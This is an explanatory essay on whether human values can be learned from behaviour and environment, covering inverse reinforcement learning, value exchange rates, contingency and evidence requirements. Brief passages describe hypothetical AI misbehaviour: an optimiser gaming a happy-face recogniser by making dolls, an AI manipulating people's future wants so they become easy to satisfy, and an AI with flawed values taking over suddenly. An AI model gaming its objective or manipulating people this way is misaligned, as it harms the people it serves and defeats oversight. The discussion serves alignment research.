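# Are human values too arbitrary to be learned from behaviour and environment?

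## The argument and the terms it uses

Value learning means building AI systems that work out what people care about from evidence, instead of following a list written by a programmer. According to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, a wiki entry on an online forum about rationality and AI, Daniel Dewey suggested the approach in 2011. His artificial agent considers many possible goals, gives each a probability based on what it has observed, and uses all of them to evaluate its actions. Nick Bostrom later discussed the idea at length in his book *Superintelligence*. One worry is that human values cannot be learned because they are accidents of evolution and history, and the compromises among them follow no rule. If so, a learner could watch people for centuries without finding out what they would want in a new situation.

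Suppose that two societies, Aster and Birch, both value individual freedom, meaning that people may live, speak and move as they like, and social cohesion, meaning that people trust one another and cooperate. Aster will give up a unit of freedom only for at least three units of cohesion, while Birch will do so for one. These units are only for illustration, since nobody can measure either quantity. Both societies vote on a compulsory year of national service, which would reduce freedom by one unit and increase cohesion by two. Birch passes the law and Aster rejects it. A learner that sees only these votes, and assumes they reflect each society's values, can infer that Aster requires more than two units of cohesion per unit of freedom and Birch no more than two. Votes on other laws would narrow both ranges. The learner must then predict what a third society, Cedar, will do, which is harder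 because Cedar has held no votes yet.

If the prices in Aster and Birch are accidental, the learner can't use them to infer Cedar's. If they depend on something else about the two societies, the learner can look for that in Cedar. A comment on *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology*, a LessWrong post on the evolutionary origin of values, gives a hypothetical example: people whose society was in danger during their formative years may weight cohesion more heavily. This would be a conditional value, meaning one whose weight depends in a regular way on circumstances.

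### Values and exchange rates

A value is something that a person or group cares about. A value bundle is all of those things together with the exchange rates among them, and an exchange rate is how much of one valued thing the person or group would give up for a unit of another. As a formula, Aster's verdict on a law is

U = w_F × F + w_C × C

where F and C are the changes in freedom and cohesion that the law would bring, and w_F and w_C are the weights Aster puts on them. The exchange rate is w_F / w_C, which is 3 for Aster and 1 for Birch. Only the ratio matters, since doubling both weights changes no decision. The national service law scores 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1 in Aster and 1 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = +1 in Birch, so one society votes it down and the other votes it through.

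Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build the same kind of model for a driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability. A short city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The driver counts efficiency double, so the city route totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4. The driver therefore takes the highway, even though it scores worse on efficiency, the value that matters more to them. A ranking of values is thus a poor guide to choices, and a learner needs the rates at which the driver trades one value for another. Those rates also depend on the units. If time were measured in minutes instead of hours, the factor of two would become a different number, but the driver's behaviour would not change.

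A fixed rate of exchange between values is a simplification, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call their version of the assumption strict. A society with very little freedom left might want more of another value in return for giving up the next unit. Some pairs of values may have no rate at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without regarding them as equal, since a small improvement to one would not decide the choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish preferences, which only rank two options, from values such as honesty or health, which are part of the reason for the ranking.

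### What would count as success

A learner is any person or machine that forms a model of someone's values from evidence. It can succeed at three tasks, each harder than the last, and much of the disagreement about value learning arises because people have different tasks in mind.

Prediction means forecasting choices of a kind the learner has already seen. After watching Aster vote on forty conscription bills, the learner can probably predict the next vote, and it could do so by copying patterns, without any concept of freedom or cohesion. Extrapolation means forecasting choices in situations unlike those observed, such as Aster's response to its first epidemic or any choice Cedar makes. Service means acting well on someone's behalf, which includes finding options that Aster's people never thought of and would welcome. Service takes more than forecasting because people make mistakes. If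 Aster was about to vote down national service because a newspaper had misreported its cost, serving Aster well would mean correcting the figure as well as predicting the vote.

*What is ambitious value learning?*, the opening post of a series on the subject, similarly distinguishes imitating humans, which at best lets a machine match their performance, from learning what they care about well enough to exceed that performance. *Alignment By Default*, an essay on what AI systems might learn without special effort, imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of humans. The simulation would predict everything those humans do in any setting, but nobody could use it to help them without first finding which part of it corresponds to the humans' values.

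Recovery means learning values well enough to predict and serve them in situations not yet observed. It does not require the learner to approve of those values. An anthropologist could know Aster's exchange rate precisely and think it foolish. Recovery also does not guarantee that the learner will act on what it knows. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, points out that people who learn why evolution made sex pleasurable do not conclude that contraception is wrong; similarly, a machine could understand its designers' intentions and have no motive to carry them out.

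### Learning values from behaviour

Designers want machines to learn values because attempts to write them down tend to leave something out, and an optimiser will push whatever its goal omits to an extreme if doing so raises the score. Soares discusses a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train a system to recognise happy faces and voices and then have a more capable system bring about as many of them as possible. The best way to score highly on that goal is to manufacture vast numbers of dolls that trigger the recogniser, because the goal doesn't require the happy thing to be a person. If dolls were forbidden, the system would turn to the next easiest trick. Soares compares learning values to recognising cats in video, where hardly anyone could write out a criterion for "cat" but engineers can train a system on examples. A comment under *But exactly how complex and fragile*, on the Effective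 Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument about errors. Someone who describes a face in words may forget the nostrils, whereas a trained model's imperfect face usually still looks like a face. Applying this to values is a guess by analogy, and the analogy could fail.

The best-developed method for learning values from conduct is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey it alongside a parallel tradition in economics. Both start from an agent that moves through a series of states. A state is a situation, for Aster perhaps the laws in force and the threats it faces. In each state the agent picks an action, such as passing a bill, and the action affects which state comes next. A reward function r(s, a) gives each pairing of state and action a number for how much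 the agent values it. Since a choice now changes what is possible later, the agent cares about a running total,

r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the agent's habit of action: for every state, the probability of each thing it might do. An observer can estimate the policy by watching. The reward function stays out of sight.

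The planner is the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy. In chess, for example, the reward is simple (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and the machine has to find good moves. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would instead infer the reward from the moves. One widely used version starts with guessed weights for the features that make up the reward, computes how an agent with those weights would behave, and compares the result with records of what people did. If the real people obtained more of a feature than the simulated ones, it raises that feature's weight. It repeats this process until the real and simulated totals match.

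The backward step depends on what the learner assumes about the planner. A perfect planner always takes the best option. Most work in AI allows for some noise, and makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(k × U), where k measures how reliably the agent picks what it values more. At k = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as k grows it approaches perfection. With k = 1, Aster, for which national service scores −1 against 0 for leaving things alone, would still pass the law about 27% of the time. With k = 5 it would do so less than 1% of the time. If Aster does pass the law one year, a learner that assumes k = 5 should revise its estimate of Aster's values sharply, while a learner that assumes k = 1 should barely change it. People's behaviour may also change while the learner observes them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to model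 human error treat a person's policy as fixed over time, an assumption that fails for someone still finding out what they like.

IRL works at scale on some tradeoffs. Rawat and Rust report that researchers applied it to 110 million trips in Google Maps, fitting a model with 360 million parameters to travellers' choices among traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. The model learned exchange rates from behaviour, but only for one narrow activity that people repeat daily, on roads the learner can map. Those conditions make the rates much easier to learn than the ones behind Aster's choice about conscription.

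### Three roles of the environment

The two sources of evidence are behaviour and the environment, but "environment" has several meanings in this debate. It can mean a setting that is varied to test the agent. Rawat and Rust explain that reward functions which predict identical behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour in another, so watching the same agent in two sufficiently different environments can rule out reward functions that watching it in only one cannot. For example, Aster could be observed at peace and under threat of invasion.

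The environment also shapes values. Danger in childhood may do this by leading people to put more weight on cohesion later, and schools, religions and arguments do it too. The two roles can interfere with each other. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one commenter objects to placing people in many simulated lives to see what they choose, because different life experiences produce different values, so the test changes what it was meant to measure. A learner that sees Aster tighten its laws under threat has to work out whether the threat is changing Aster's values or only how Aster acts on the values it already had.

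People also arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so the arrangement is evidence of what they wanted. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) built a learner that uses this evidence in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In one small simulated world, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. The vase is unbroken, although Alice has been walking about in the room. If she didn't mind breaking vases, she would probably have broken this one, so the robot walks round it. In another world, the robot receives no instructions, sees apples in a basket near some trees, and starts picking apples. Shah and colleagues also show that the method fails when the vase stands far from any route Alice would have taken. Its survival is then no evidence of her wishes, and the robot breaks it. The robot also had to be given a model of how its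 world worked, so that it could distinguish Alice's effects from nature's. Aster's open borders and unguarded squares might similarly be evidence of how much its people value freedom, unless nobody there ever had a reason to close them.

### The argument in four premises

The case against recovery runs as follows.

1. Human values are contingent: with a different evolutionary or cultural history, people would have had different ones.
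2. Those values consist largely of exchange rates, and no principle fixes the rates.
3. People's behaviour leaves the rates open, because many sets of rates fit the same choices.
4. The environment does not supply what behaviour leaves out.

Therefore no learner can recover human values.

Writers on AI have supported each premise, though most draw milder conclusions. For premise 1, *Thou Art Godshatter*, an influential essay on how evolution produced human motives, describes organisms acquiring separate rewards for eating, nest-building, helping siblings, forming alliances and much else, without themselves holding a single aim that unites these rewards. *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, adds cultural accidents to the biological ones. It suggests that people wince at a stranger's stubbed toe because early humans predicted others by using their own brains as a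 model, and that the movement against slavery owed much to a specifically Christian belief in the equality of souls. The page uses this history to argue that AI systems will not come to want what humans want without a great deal of work. This claim is about motivation, and it could be true even if the systems knew perfectly well what humans want.

Premise 2 draws on cases like the choice between political freedom and material security, where Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a person's reasons may not settle the matter. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* adds that IRL needs more demonstrations to learn human values the more independent dimensions those values have. Premise 3 rests on the problem with planners. *Training human models is an unsolved problem* points out that a learner that takes people to be perfect choosers must conclude that they see some intrinsic worth in lottery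 tickets and in driving without a seat belt, and that each allowance it makes for laziness or bias leaves their values less determined. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* cites a mathematical result with a similar conclusion, but grants that most people can see what others want most of the time. For premise 4, a sceptic can point to the far-away vase, or to *If Anyone Builds It*, where culture is a difficult cause to work with because one would have to predict how a society's arguments will go as well as that it will have them.

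The argument also relies on the assumption, usually unstated, that the learner has only behaviour and environment to learn from. Behaviour must then include what people say and write, or the conclusion would cover only learners without access to speech or writing. The learner must also lack any useful head start. Humans have one when they interpret each other, because they can use their own similar brains as a guide. A machine's designers might provide a substitute, but whether they can do so without already knowing the answer is part of the dispute over premise 3.

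Few critics deny premise 1, but they question what it contributes, because values that could have turned out differently had history gone otherwise may still have a pattern to learn. One reply to premise 2 is that many values derive from a smaller number of basic ones, which would fix some of the rates. Against premise 3, critics argue that modest assumptions about how people plan, or more varied observations, narrow the candidates until the remaining differences hardly affect any choice. Conditional values bear on premises 2 and 4 together. If danger in childhood reliably changes how much people will give up for freedom, then a rule governs that rate, and Cedar's history is evidence of what the rate will be. Someone who points to what trained AI systems have already learned about human values disputes the conclusion directly, but still has to explain which premise is false.

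## What "arbitrary" can mean here

Aster gives up a unit of freedom only for three units of cohesion. Someone who calls that rate arbitrary could mean any of five things.

1. The rate is contingent. With a different history, Aster would have had a different one.
2. The rate lacks a justification. No argument shows that three is right and that Birch, at one, is mistaken.
3. Aster's verdicts are incompressible. It has a separate verdict on every law, and no rule much shorter than the full list would reproduce them.
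4. Rates vary without system. Each society has a steady rate, but nothing about its history or surroundings helps anyone predict it.
5. The rate is indeterminate. Aster's voters would go either way depending on the wording of the ballot, and no further fact makes one result the true one.

Traffic rules show how different these claims are. Britain could have settled on driving on the right, and nobody can show that the left is better, yet a visitor learns the rule in a minute. The differences between countries are also partly systematic. Most former British colonies drive on the left, so a traveller who knows some history can often guess the rule before arriving. If each country's rule had been chosen by coin toss, history wouldn't help, but a visitor could still learn the rule by watching the traffic. If the side had been chosen at random for each street, a driver would have to learn the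 town street by street. On an island whose only car keeps to the middle of the road, there is no fact about which side people drive on, so no amount of watching could reveal one.

Contingency and lack of justification therefore do not make values harder to learn. Incompressible values would be slow to learn and impossible to extrapolate. Unsystematic variation would stop a learner from using Aster's votes to predict Cedar's, though the learner could still estimate Cedar's rate from Cedar's own votes. If values were indeterminate on some questions, there would be nothing to learn on those questions.

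### Values without a justification

A well-known argument that human values are unjustified starts from the fact that they evolved. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, points out that people in most cultures think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that someone who helps them deserves help in return. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they should kill another man's offspring, and the mothers would not resent them for it.

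Street then asks how natural selection relates to truths about value, supposing that such truths hold whatever anyone thinks. If there is no relation, only an extraordinary coincidence would make human judgements match them. Street thinks the judgements spread because they linked people's circumstances to responses that helped them reproduce, and that their truth played no part. She finds this simpler and better than the explanation that our ancestors survived because they could perceive truths about value. She concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who do the valuing.

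Philosophers dispute the conclusion, but the explanation describes something a learner could pick up. Street compares the judgement that one should return a favour with the reflex of pulling a hand from a hot surface. Each pairs a type of circumstance with a type of response, and an observer can learn the pairing without deciding whether the response is right.

Knowing where a value came from can help an observer even when it gives the person who holds the value reason to doubt it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, imagine someone who discovers that a pill made them believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could be true by luck, but its holder has lost their grounds for it. Anyone else who hears about the pill can predict what that person will say about baobabs. Dale and Saad also mention etiquette, where this kind of argument doesn't apply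 because people's attitudes determine what is polite. For AI, they think the difficulty lies in choosing values. An engineer whose evidence suggests that evolution has left her values deeply mistaken should hesitate to align an AI with them, even if she could describe them exactly.

### A language and a codebook

Languages are contingent and unjustified too. English speakers could have used another word for a dog, as French speakers do. Children still learn the words, and they go beyond what they have heard. A child who has learned how to form plurals will say "drones" correctly without having heard it. By contrast, a spy with enough deciphered messages could learn a codebook that gives each of 5,000 words its own random five-digit number, but only one entry at a time. After learning 4,999 entries, the spy would have a 1 in 95,001 chance of guessing the last, hardly better than the 1 in 100,000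 chance for the first.

Languages have some of both. Vocabulary is much like a codebook, while grammar lets people understand sentences nobody has spoken before. Whether values resemble a language depends on how many of people's judgments follow from a compact set of rules.

Some evidence that values follow rules comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is better known for insisting that they are complex. His 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary machine that brings about any outcome its owner can specify. The owner's mother is in a burning building, so the owner asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck, and each further patch leaves some other disaster open. Yudkowsky observes that nobody's brain contains a prerecorded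 rule against blowing up a burning building with their mother inside. People foresee that she would die, and they don't want her to. A limited number of concerns, applied to whatever a person foresees, can produce judgements about an unlimited number of cases. Yudkowsky accepts that some finite description covers every judgement a person would make, but adds that this description need not be small.

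When Yudkowsky calls values incompressible, he means that no slogan such as "maximise happiness" captures them. This is a much weaker claim than saying that values are as arbitrary as a codebook. A thousand-page grammar of English can't be reduced to a slogan either, but it is far shorter than a list of the sentences it covers. The size of the genome roughly limits how much information the inherited part of human values can contain. A comment under *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* gives that size as about 4 gigabytes, but three billion letters at two bits each come to less than one gigabyte.

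Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* still gives two reasons to expect a large codebook. One is an imagined conversation in which an AI asks what counts as worthwhile happiness. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny programs receiving high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and after more correction, a person living in a simulation. None of the earlier answers settles the next question. Yudkowsky calls this "a very bad example" that may still convey the right intuition. The example also gives the AI almost no background knowledge. An AI that already knew a lot about people might have guessed, after the first correction, that people want their friends to be real.

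The other reason is a counting argument. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand bytes, but only about 256⁹⁹⁰ descriptions of 990 bytes or fewer, so at most about one string in 10²⁴ has a description at least ten bytes shorter than itself. (Yudkowsky gives a much looser bound of 1 in 1,024.) The argument holds for strings picked at random, but human values did not come about that way. Ordinary software can shrink a long file of English prose to less than half its size because the prose follows the rules of English.

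The comparison with language also has weak points. As a group, competent speakers can hardly be wrong about their own language, but people often act against their own values, so a learner that copies their behaviour will copy their mistakes too. Children, unlike an AI, have the same kind of brain as the adults they learn from. And speakers need others to understand them, so a word that children can't pick up soon dies out. Some values are under similar pressure. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge points out that nobody knows at birth what duty or charity is, so each generation has to put such ideas into a form the next can learn. But parents don't teach their children exactly how much freedom to trade for cohesion, and such trade-offs may be much harder to learn than the words for the values involved.

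Mistakes about values can also do more harm than mistakes about language. A foreigner who knows 95% of the words in a conversation can usually follow it. But Yudkowsky suggests that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness might produce none of the value, because the missing 50 bytes contained the requirement that someone be conscious to enjoy it.

### How accidental human values are

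Yudkowsky made this argument about missing pieces at more length in *Value is Fragile* (2009), using boredom as the main example. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it for ever. Intelligence alone would not prevent this, because an agent that tries new things only because doing so is useful will stop when it no longer helps. A diner who cares only about the quality of each meal would try the twenty restaurants in town and then eat at the best one every night. Most people would get tired of it, and Yudkowsky thinks that this desire for novelty for its own sake is one particular product of human evolution.

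*But exactly how complex and fragile* predicts that trained systems will make milder errors than leaving a value out. It adds that imperfect values are most dangerous if an AI takes over suddenly. If people can keep correcting their systems, the outcome depends on whether correction keeps pace with the systems' growing influence. This seems right, but people have to notice an error before they can correct it, and they may find a badly designed society attractive for years, even though they can see at once that a face looks wrong.

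According to *Thou Art Godshatter*, evolution gave people many separate wants instead of the single aim of leaving descendants because no early brain could have worked out from that aim what to do from day to day. It could, however, quickly learn which foods tasted good. A child who liked fatty food was more likely to survive the winter. Winters are no longer dangerous, but people still like fatty food and now enjoy chocolate. They also use contraception, even though it means leaving fewer descendants.

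The text on If Anyone Builds It extends this account to kindness. The writers guess that friendship, romantic love and family feeling blurred into general goodwill among ancestors who were not yet clever enough to work out whom to help. An alien species that was good at mathematics before it became social might have evolved to treat one individual as 50% kin and another as 12.5%, and never come to care about strangers. Culture added further accidents. Christians who believed in the equality of souls felt bound to send missionaries abroad, so the belief may have spread partly because it led believers to spread it. The writers are unsure how often kindness would appear among aliens. If humans met many alien species and only 1% of them cared about beings unlike themselves, the writers would be "only saddened, not shocked".

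Much of this is speculation, as the text acknowledges, and nobody can rerun history to check it. The religious example is also questionable, because the Mohists in China taught impartial care for everyone centuries before Christianity. Universal concern can therefore arise in other ways, even if the campaign against slavery grew out of Christian belief. But the general claim that values are contingent doesn't depend on every detail being right. Street's example of lions is enough to show that evolution can produce very different feelings about offspring.

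These writers mainly argue that an AI will not come to share human values by itself. *If Anyone Builds It* says that an AI could do much of what people do without any kindness, just as a robot arm does much of what a human arm does without any blood. In a May 2024 note at the head of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky says that the example of the burning building does not involve an AI. The essay's point is the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning the length of their shortest full description. Within a larger argument, that length bears on what it takes to make a superintelligence want the right things. Yudkowsky rejects the reading that a superintelligence would have trouble understanding or predicting human values. The definition in *Complexity of value*, which presents value learning as a response to complexity, is similar. It concerns an AI that has to be complete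 when its builders finish it, with no further data from humans.

Two of their points do bear on learning. An AI lacks the head start that humans get from having similar brains, so it has to build its model of people from nothing. Human-labelled examples may also never include the cases that would reveal some of what people value. Yudkowsky worries that 50 bytes in the thousand would remain ambiguous. Both points mean that a learner needs more or better evidence, and neither depends on values being accidental.

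### Whether competition produces similar values

Millidge thinks that writers in this tradition exaggerate how accidental values are. People who form a group can defeat people who fight alone, so competition itself favours cooperation, and many human drives help sustain it. Affection holds allies together, anger deters cheating, and envy turns people against anyone gaining enough power to ignore the rest. Play and curiosity are ways of exploring. Since many other animals have such drives, Millidge thinks societies of AIs might develop similar ones.

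A standard example from game theory shows why repeated dealings matter. Two partners each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a cheat who exploits a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. In a single meeting, cheating pays better whatever the partner does. Now suppose that after each meeting there is a 90% chance of another, and that the partner stops cooperating for good after one betrayal. Someone who always cooperates can expect

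3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30

in total. Someone who always cheats gets 5 at once and 1 at each later meeting, which comes to

5 + 0.9 × 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 14.

Millidge lists several conditions under which values like ours develop, including memory, repeated meetings, roughly equal power, gains from trade, good communication, and minds too limited to calculate every time whether stealing would benefit them. On this account, "do not steal" is a simple rule that people use in place of a calculation they cannot perform. An agent that could perform it might cooperate all its life without valuing honesty.

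But evolution could have solved the same problems in other ways, and often has. The same competition that produced humans also produced lions, bonobos and ants. Bonobos have sex with many partners in all kinds of circumstances, and Street imagines creatures modelled on the social insects who would see their own survival as good only to the extent that it helped the community. Part of the disagreement comes from how finely each side describes a drive. Affection in the sense of preferring the company of partners who have helped before is probably common wherever animals cooperate, but human friendship, with its jokes, confidences and particular duties, may have evolved only once.

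Even the coarse description lets a learner that has never observed Cedar expect its people to resent cheats and favour their friends, because societies that live by repeated cooperation tend to need both. So, contrary to premise 4, the environment does provide some evidence about values. But that evidence does not extend to exchange rates. Aster survives at three to one and Birch at one to one, so competition alone has not fixed the rate, and a learner would have to find out what else distinguishes them.

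### Where there is no fact to learn

Everything so far assumes that people have values for a learner to find. Armstrong (2017), in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, doubts this for many questions and cites a 1950 survey of Americans. When interviewers first asked whether communist journalists should be allowed to report freely from the United States, 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be allowed to do the same from the Soviet Union. When the order was reversed, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% then supported the communist ones.

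Armstrong's explanation is that most people were mildly attached to both press freedom and their own country, and that the first question brought one or the other to mind. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer gave their real values. A learner could still predict the answers well, since the order of the questions had a large and regular effect. But it could not use the answers to act on these people's view of communist journalists, because many of them had no settled view. If the two groups of respondents were alike, at least 37% would have changed their answer with the order. If it is also true that nobody would have changed in the opposite direction, the other 63% would have answered the same way in either order.

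Armstrong argues that unsettled values also create a danger. If what people will want depends on what happens to them, a capable AI told to satisfy their future wants could arrange events so that they come to want something easy to provide.

Some people who write about AI safety go further and say that human values do not exist as such. On this view, "values" is a convenient description of behaviour that has many causes, much as a ridge with three peaks can count as one mountain or three. They cite experiments in which circumstances affected behaviour more than character did. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students to give a talk and placed a man in apparent distress on their route. About 10% of the students in a hurry stopped to help, against 63% of those with time to spare. The experiment is a good reason not to predict people's conduct from their professed values alone,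 but it does not show that the students had no values. Those in a hurry may have cared about both the man and being on time. Hurry also affected behaviour in a regular way, so a learner could include it in its model. Similarly, people who disagree about how many mountains the ridge contains can still agree about its shape, and so about where a climber would fall.

In the 2018 essay *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding argues that the gaps are much larger than odd survey questions suggest. Some people think the ideal future population is zero and others think it is enormous, so no single set of goals could suit all of humanity. Vinding thinks one person's preferences also leave most future questions open, because a brain cannot hold enough information to rank every state of the world or answer every future dilemma. Our present preferences about alien forms of consciousness may be as uninformative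 as our ancestors' preferences about space colonisation were ten million years ago.

The brain does not have to store each ranking separately, like an entry in the codebook, so the argument about information is not decisive. Anyone who understands numbers can say which of two is larger without having seen either before, and a person who thinks that fewer deaths are better already has a view about countless disasters they have never imagined. Vinding's other argument, that a little new information can reverse someone's view, is harder to answer. A few unfamiliar arguments moved Vinding from classical utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, to a negative version that focuses on reducing suffering. If hearing the same arguments in another order would have led him to a different view, there may be no fact about what he would think once he had heard them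 all.

Even so, many decisions do not depend on the unsettled part. Suppose that Aster has no exact rate, but its people would always refuse less than two and a half units of cohesion for a unit of freedom and always accept more than four. Between those limits, their votes depend on the wording of the ballot. The national service law offers only two units, so it fails under any wording, and a law that offered five would pass. A learner that has found this range knows everything there is to know about the rate. On larger questions, *If Anyone Builds It* expects that a great majority of people would choose life on Earth continuing over everything dying. It also recalls that legislators with opposed outlooks agreed about leaded petrol once it was clear that lead was damaging children's brains, so some apparent conflicts of value are disagreements about facts. Vinding accepts that people can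 build coarse rules into their machines, but he thinks they cannot hope for anything more precise.

Whether coarse rules are enough depends on the task. An AI that books train tickets will rarely face a question that its user's values leave open, but one that plans institutions for the next few centuries would face such questions constantly. Asking people what they want won't always help, because the way the AI asks may produce the answer. Armstrong concludes that somebody has to choose how to fill the gaps, and that this choice will express values too. He gives the example of people deciding, probably while sober, whether they show their true values when drunk.

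## Tradeoffs and how much evidence they demand

Where people's values do settle a question, a learner needs more than a list of what they care about to find out how. Aster and Birch value the same two things but vote differently on national service. Even two shoppers who both rank sustainability above safety may buy different kettles, if one would give up three points of safety for a point of sustainability and the other would give up only one and a half.

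Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses shopping to explain why nobody can write human values into a program. Buyers care about price, reliability, bulk, the effort of getting the product and whether they want to support the seller, and they think of more criteria as they go. A programmer who stopped at 24 criteria would still have to score every product on qualities such as elegance, decide how much each criterion counts, and work out whether to add the scores or combine them in a more complicated way. Heylighen nevertheless expects language models to absorb values from human writing. His 24 criteria are a convenient basis for estimating how much evidence a learner would need.

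### Counting the questions

Suppose the learner already knows how every product scores on all 24 criteria, and the shopper simply adds up the weighted scores. Only ratios matter, so one criterion can serve as the unit, which leaves 23 weights to find. The learner can find each one by offering pairs of products that differ only on that criterion and on the unit. If it knows that a weight lies between 0 and 10, it starts with a pair that would leave the shopper indifferent at 5. The answer rules out half the range, and the next question halves what remains. Seven questions shrink the range by a factor of 2⁷ = 128, which fixes the weight to better than one part in 100. For all the weights, the learner needs

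23 × 7 = 161

questions, which a patient shopper could answer in an afternoon. No method could do much better with yes-or-no questions, because each answer carries at most one bit of information, and locating 23 weights to one part in 100 takes 153 bits.

Real shoppers would be harder to learn from. If they gave the wrong answer one time in ten, each answer would give only about half a bit of information, and the learner would need about twice as many. A learner that could only watch shoppers choose between random pairs of products would need about 200 choices to fix one weight as precisely as seven well-chosen questions do, because most choices would only confirm what it had already inferred. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a learner that avoids this problem by asking an expert what to do in the most informative situations. More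 data of any kind may not help if the learner is wrong about how the shopper's choices relate to their values.

The number of questions needed rises much faster once the weighted scores no longer just add up. A shopper might accept a bulky suitcase that will last for decades but not a bulky one that will soon break, so bulk and reliability interact. If each of the 276 pairs of criteria (24 × 23 / 2) has its own interaction, the learner has 299 numbers to find and needs 2,093 questions. Without interactions, a list twice as long, with 48 criteria, would need only 329 questions. If every combination of any number of the 24 criteria had its own effect, the learner would have nearly 17 million numbers to find and would need about 117 million questions.

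The number of questions multiplies again when weights depend on context. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) models people's choices between two chatbot answers using weights that depend on the question and both answers. When someone asks for a fact, for example, accuracy counts for far more than politeness. If our shopper had separate weights and interactions for each of ten kinds of occasion, the learner would need 20,930 questions. A rule linking these numbers to the occasion could reduce that. For example, if each number rose or fell in a straight line with the shopper's income, two numbers would replace every ten, and 4,186 questions would be enough.

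So learning a long list of values takes fairly little evidence, and most of the evidence is needed for interactions and contexts that follow no rule. How many of the 276 interactions would ever change a purchase is an empirical question, and the answer may be very few.

### The argument for few dimensions

Gunnar Zarncke's January 2026 essay, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, focuses more on the number of values. Zarncke argues that evolution had to steer behaviour through a few narrow channels in the brain, so that a small genetic change could alter one kind of behaviour without affecting the rest. Values that pass through such channels would come out somewhat inconsistent, much as a heavily compressed photograph comes out blotchy. Zarncke therefore takes the inconsistency of human values as a sign that they have few dimensions, which would make them easier to learn, although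 people often take it as a reason to think machines can't learn them.

The numbers in the essay come from a theorem by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner watches an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of k known features, where each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. It looks for a policy that accumulates about as much of each feature as the expert does. Abbeel and Ng prove that it suffices to see

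m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

demonstrations. The discount factor γ does the same job as β in Rawat and Rust's running total, so the expert in effect looks about 1 / (1 − γ) steps ahead. The learner's total reward may fall short of the expert's by ε, and δ is the probability that it does worse than that.

Zarncke sets ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05. With ten features and γ = 0.9, a horizon of about ten steps, the formula gives 200,000 × ln 400, or about 1.2 million demonstrations. With a thousand features and γ = 0.99, a horizon of about a hundred steps, it gives 21 billion. Zarncke thinks the task would be hopeless if it needed 20 billion demonstrations, but might be solvable if that number fell by a factor of about 200. Going from a thousand features to ten, with γ unchanged, reduces it by a factor of 177. Zarncke expresses confidence in the direction of this argument but not in the numbers.

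The caution about the numbers is justified because Abbeel and Ng prove that so many demonstrations are enough, not that a learner needs anything like that many. In their driving simulation, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that caused as many as possible. For the simulation's 15 features, the formula gives 1.9 million demonstrations even at the shorter horizon, but the learner reproduced all five styles from one demonstration of each. However, the researchers judged this by eye and chose which of the learned policies to keep.

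The tolerance is also stricter than the 10% Zarncke describes. Zarncke's ε is 0.1, but the total reward can reach 10 at the shorter horizon and 100 at the longer one, so the tolerance is 1% or 0.1% of the maximum. A tolerance of 10% of the maximum would reduce the requirement to about 12,000 demonstrations for ten features and 2.1 million for a thousand, at either horizon.

Even the steep rise in required evidence with the number of features comes mostly from the method of proof. Abbeel and Ng measure the learner's error across all the features together, so the error they can allow on each one shrinks as the number of features grows. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire limit only the largest single error, which is enough because the weights have a fixed total. The number of features then appears in their theorem only inside the logarithm. Similarly,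 a pollster who asks a thousand questions instead of ten needs less than twice as many voters to keep the largest error equally small, since every voter answers every question.

| Features | γ | Sufficient demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng | Sufficient demonstrations, Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 212 million | 1.9 million |
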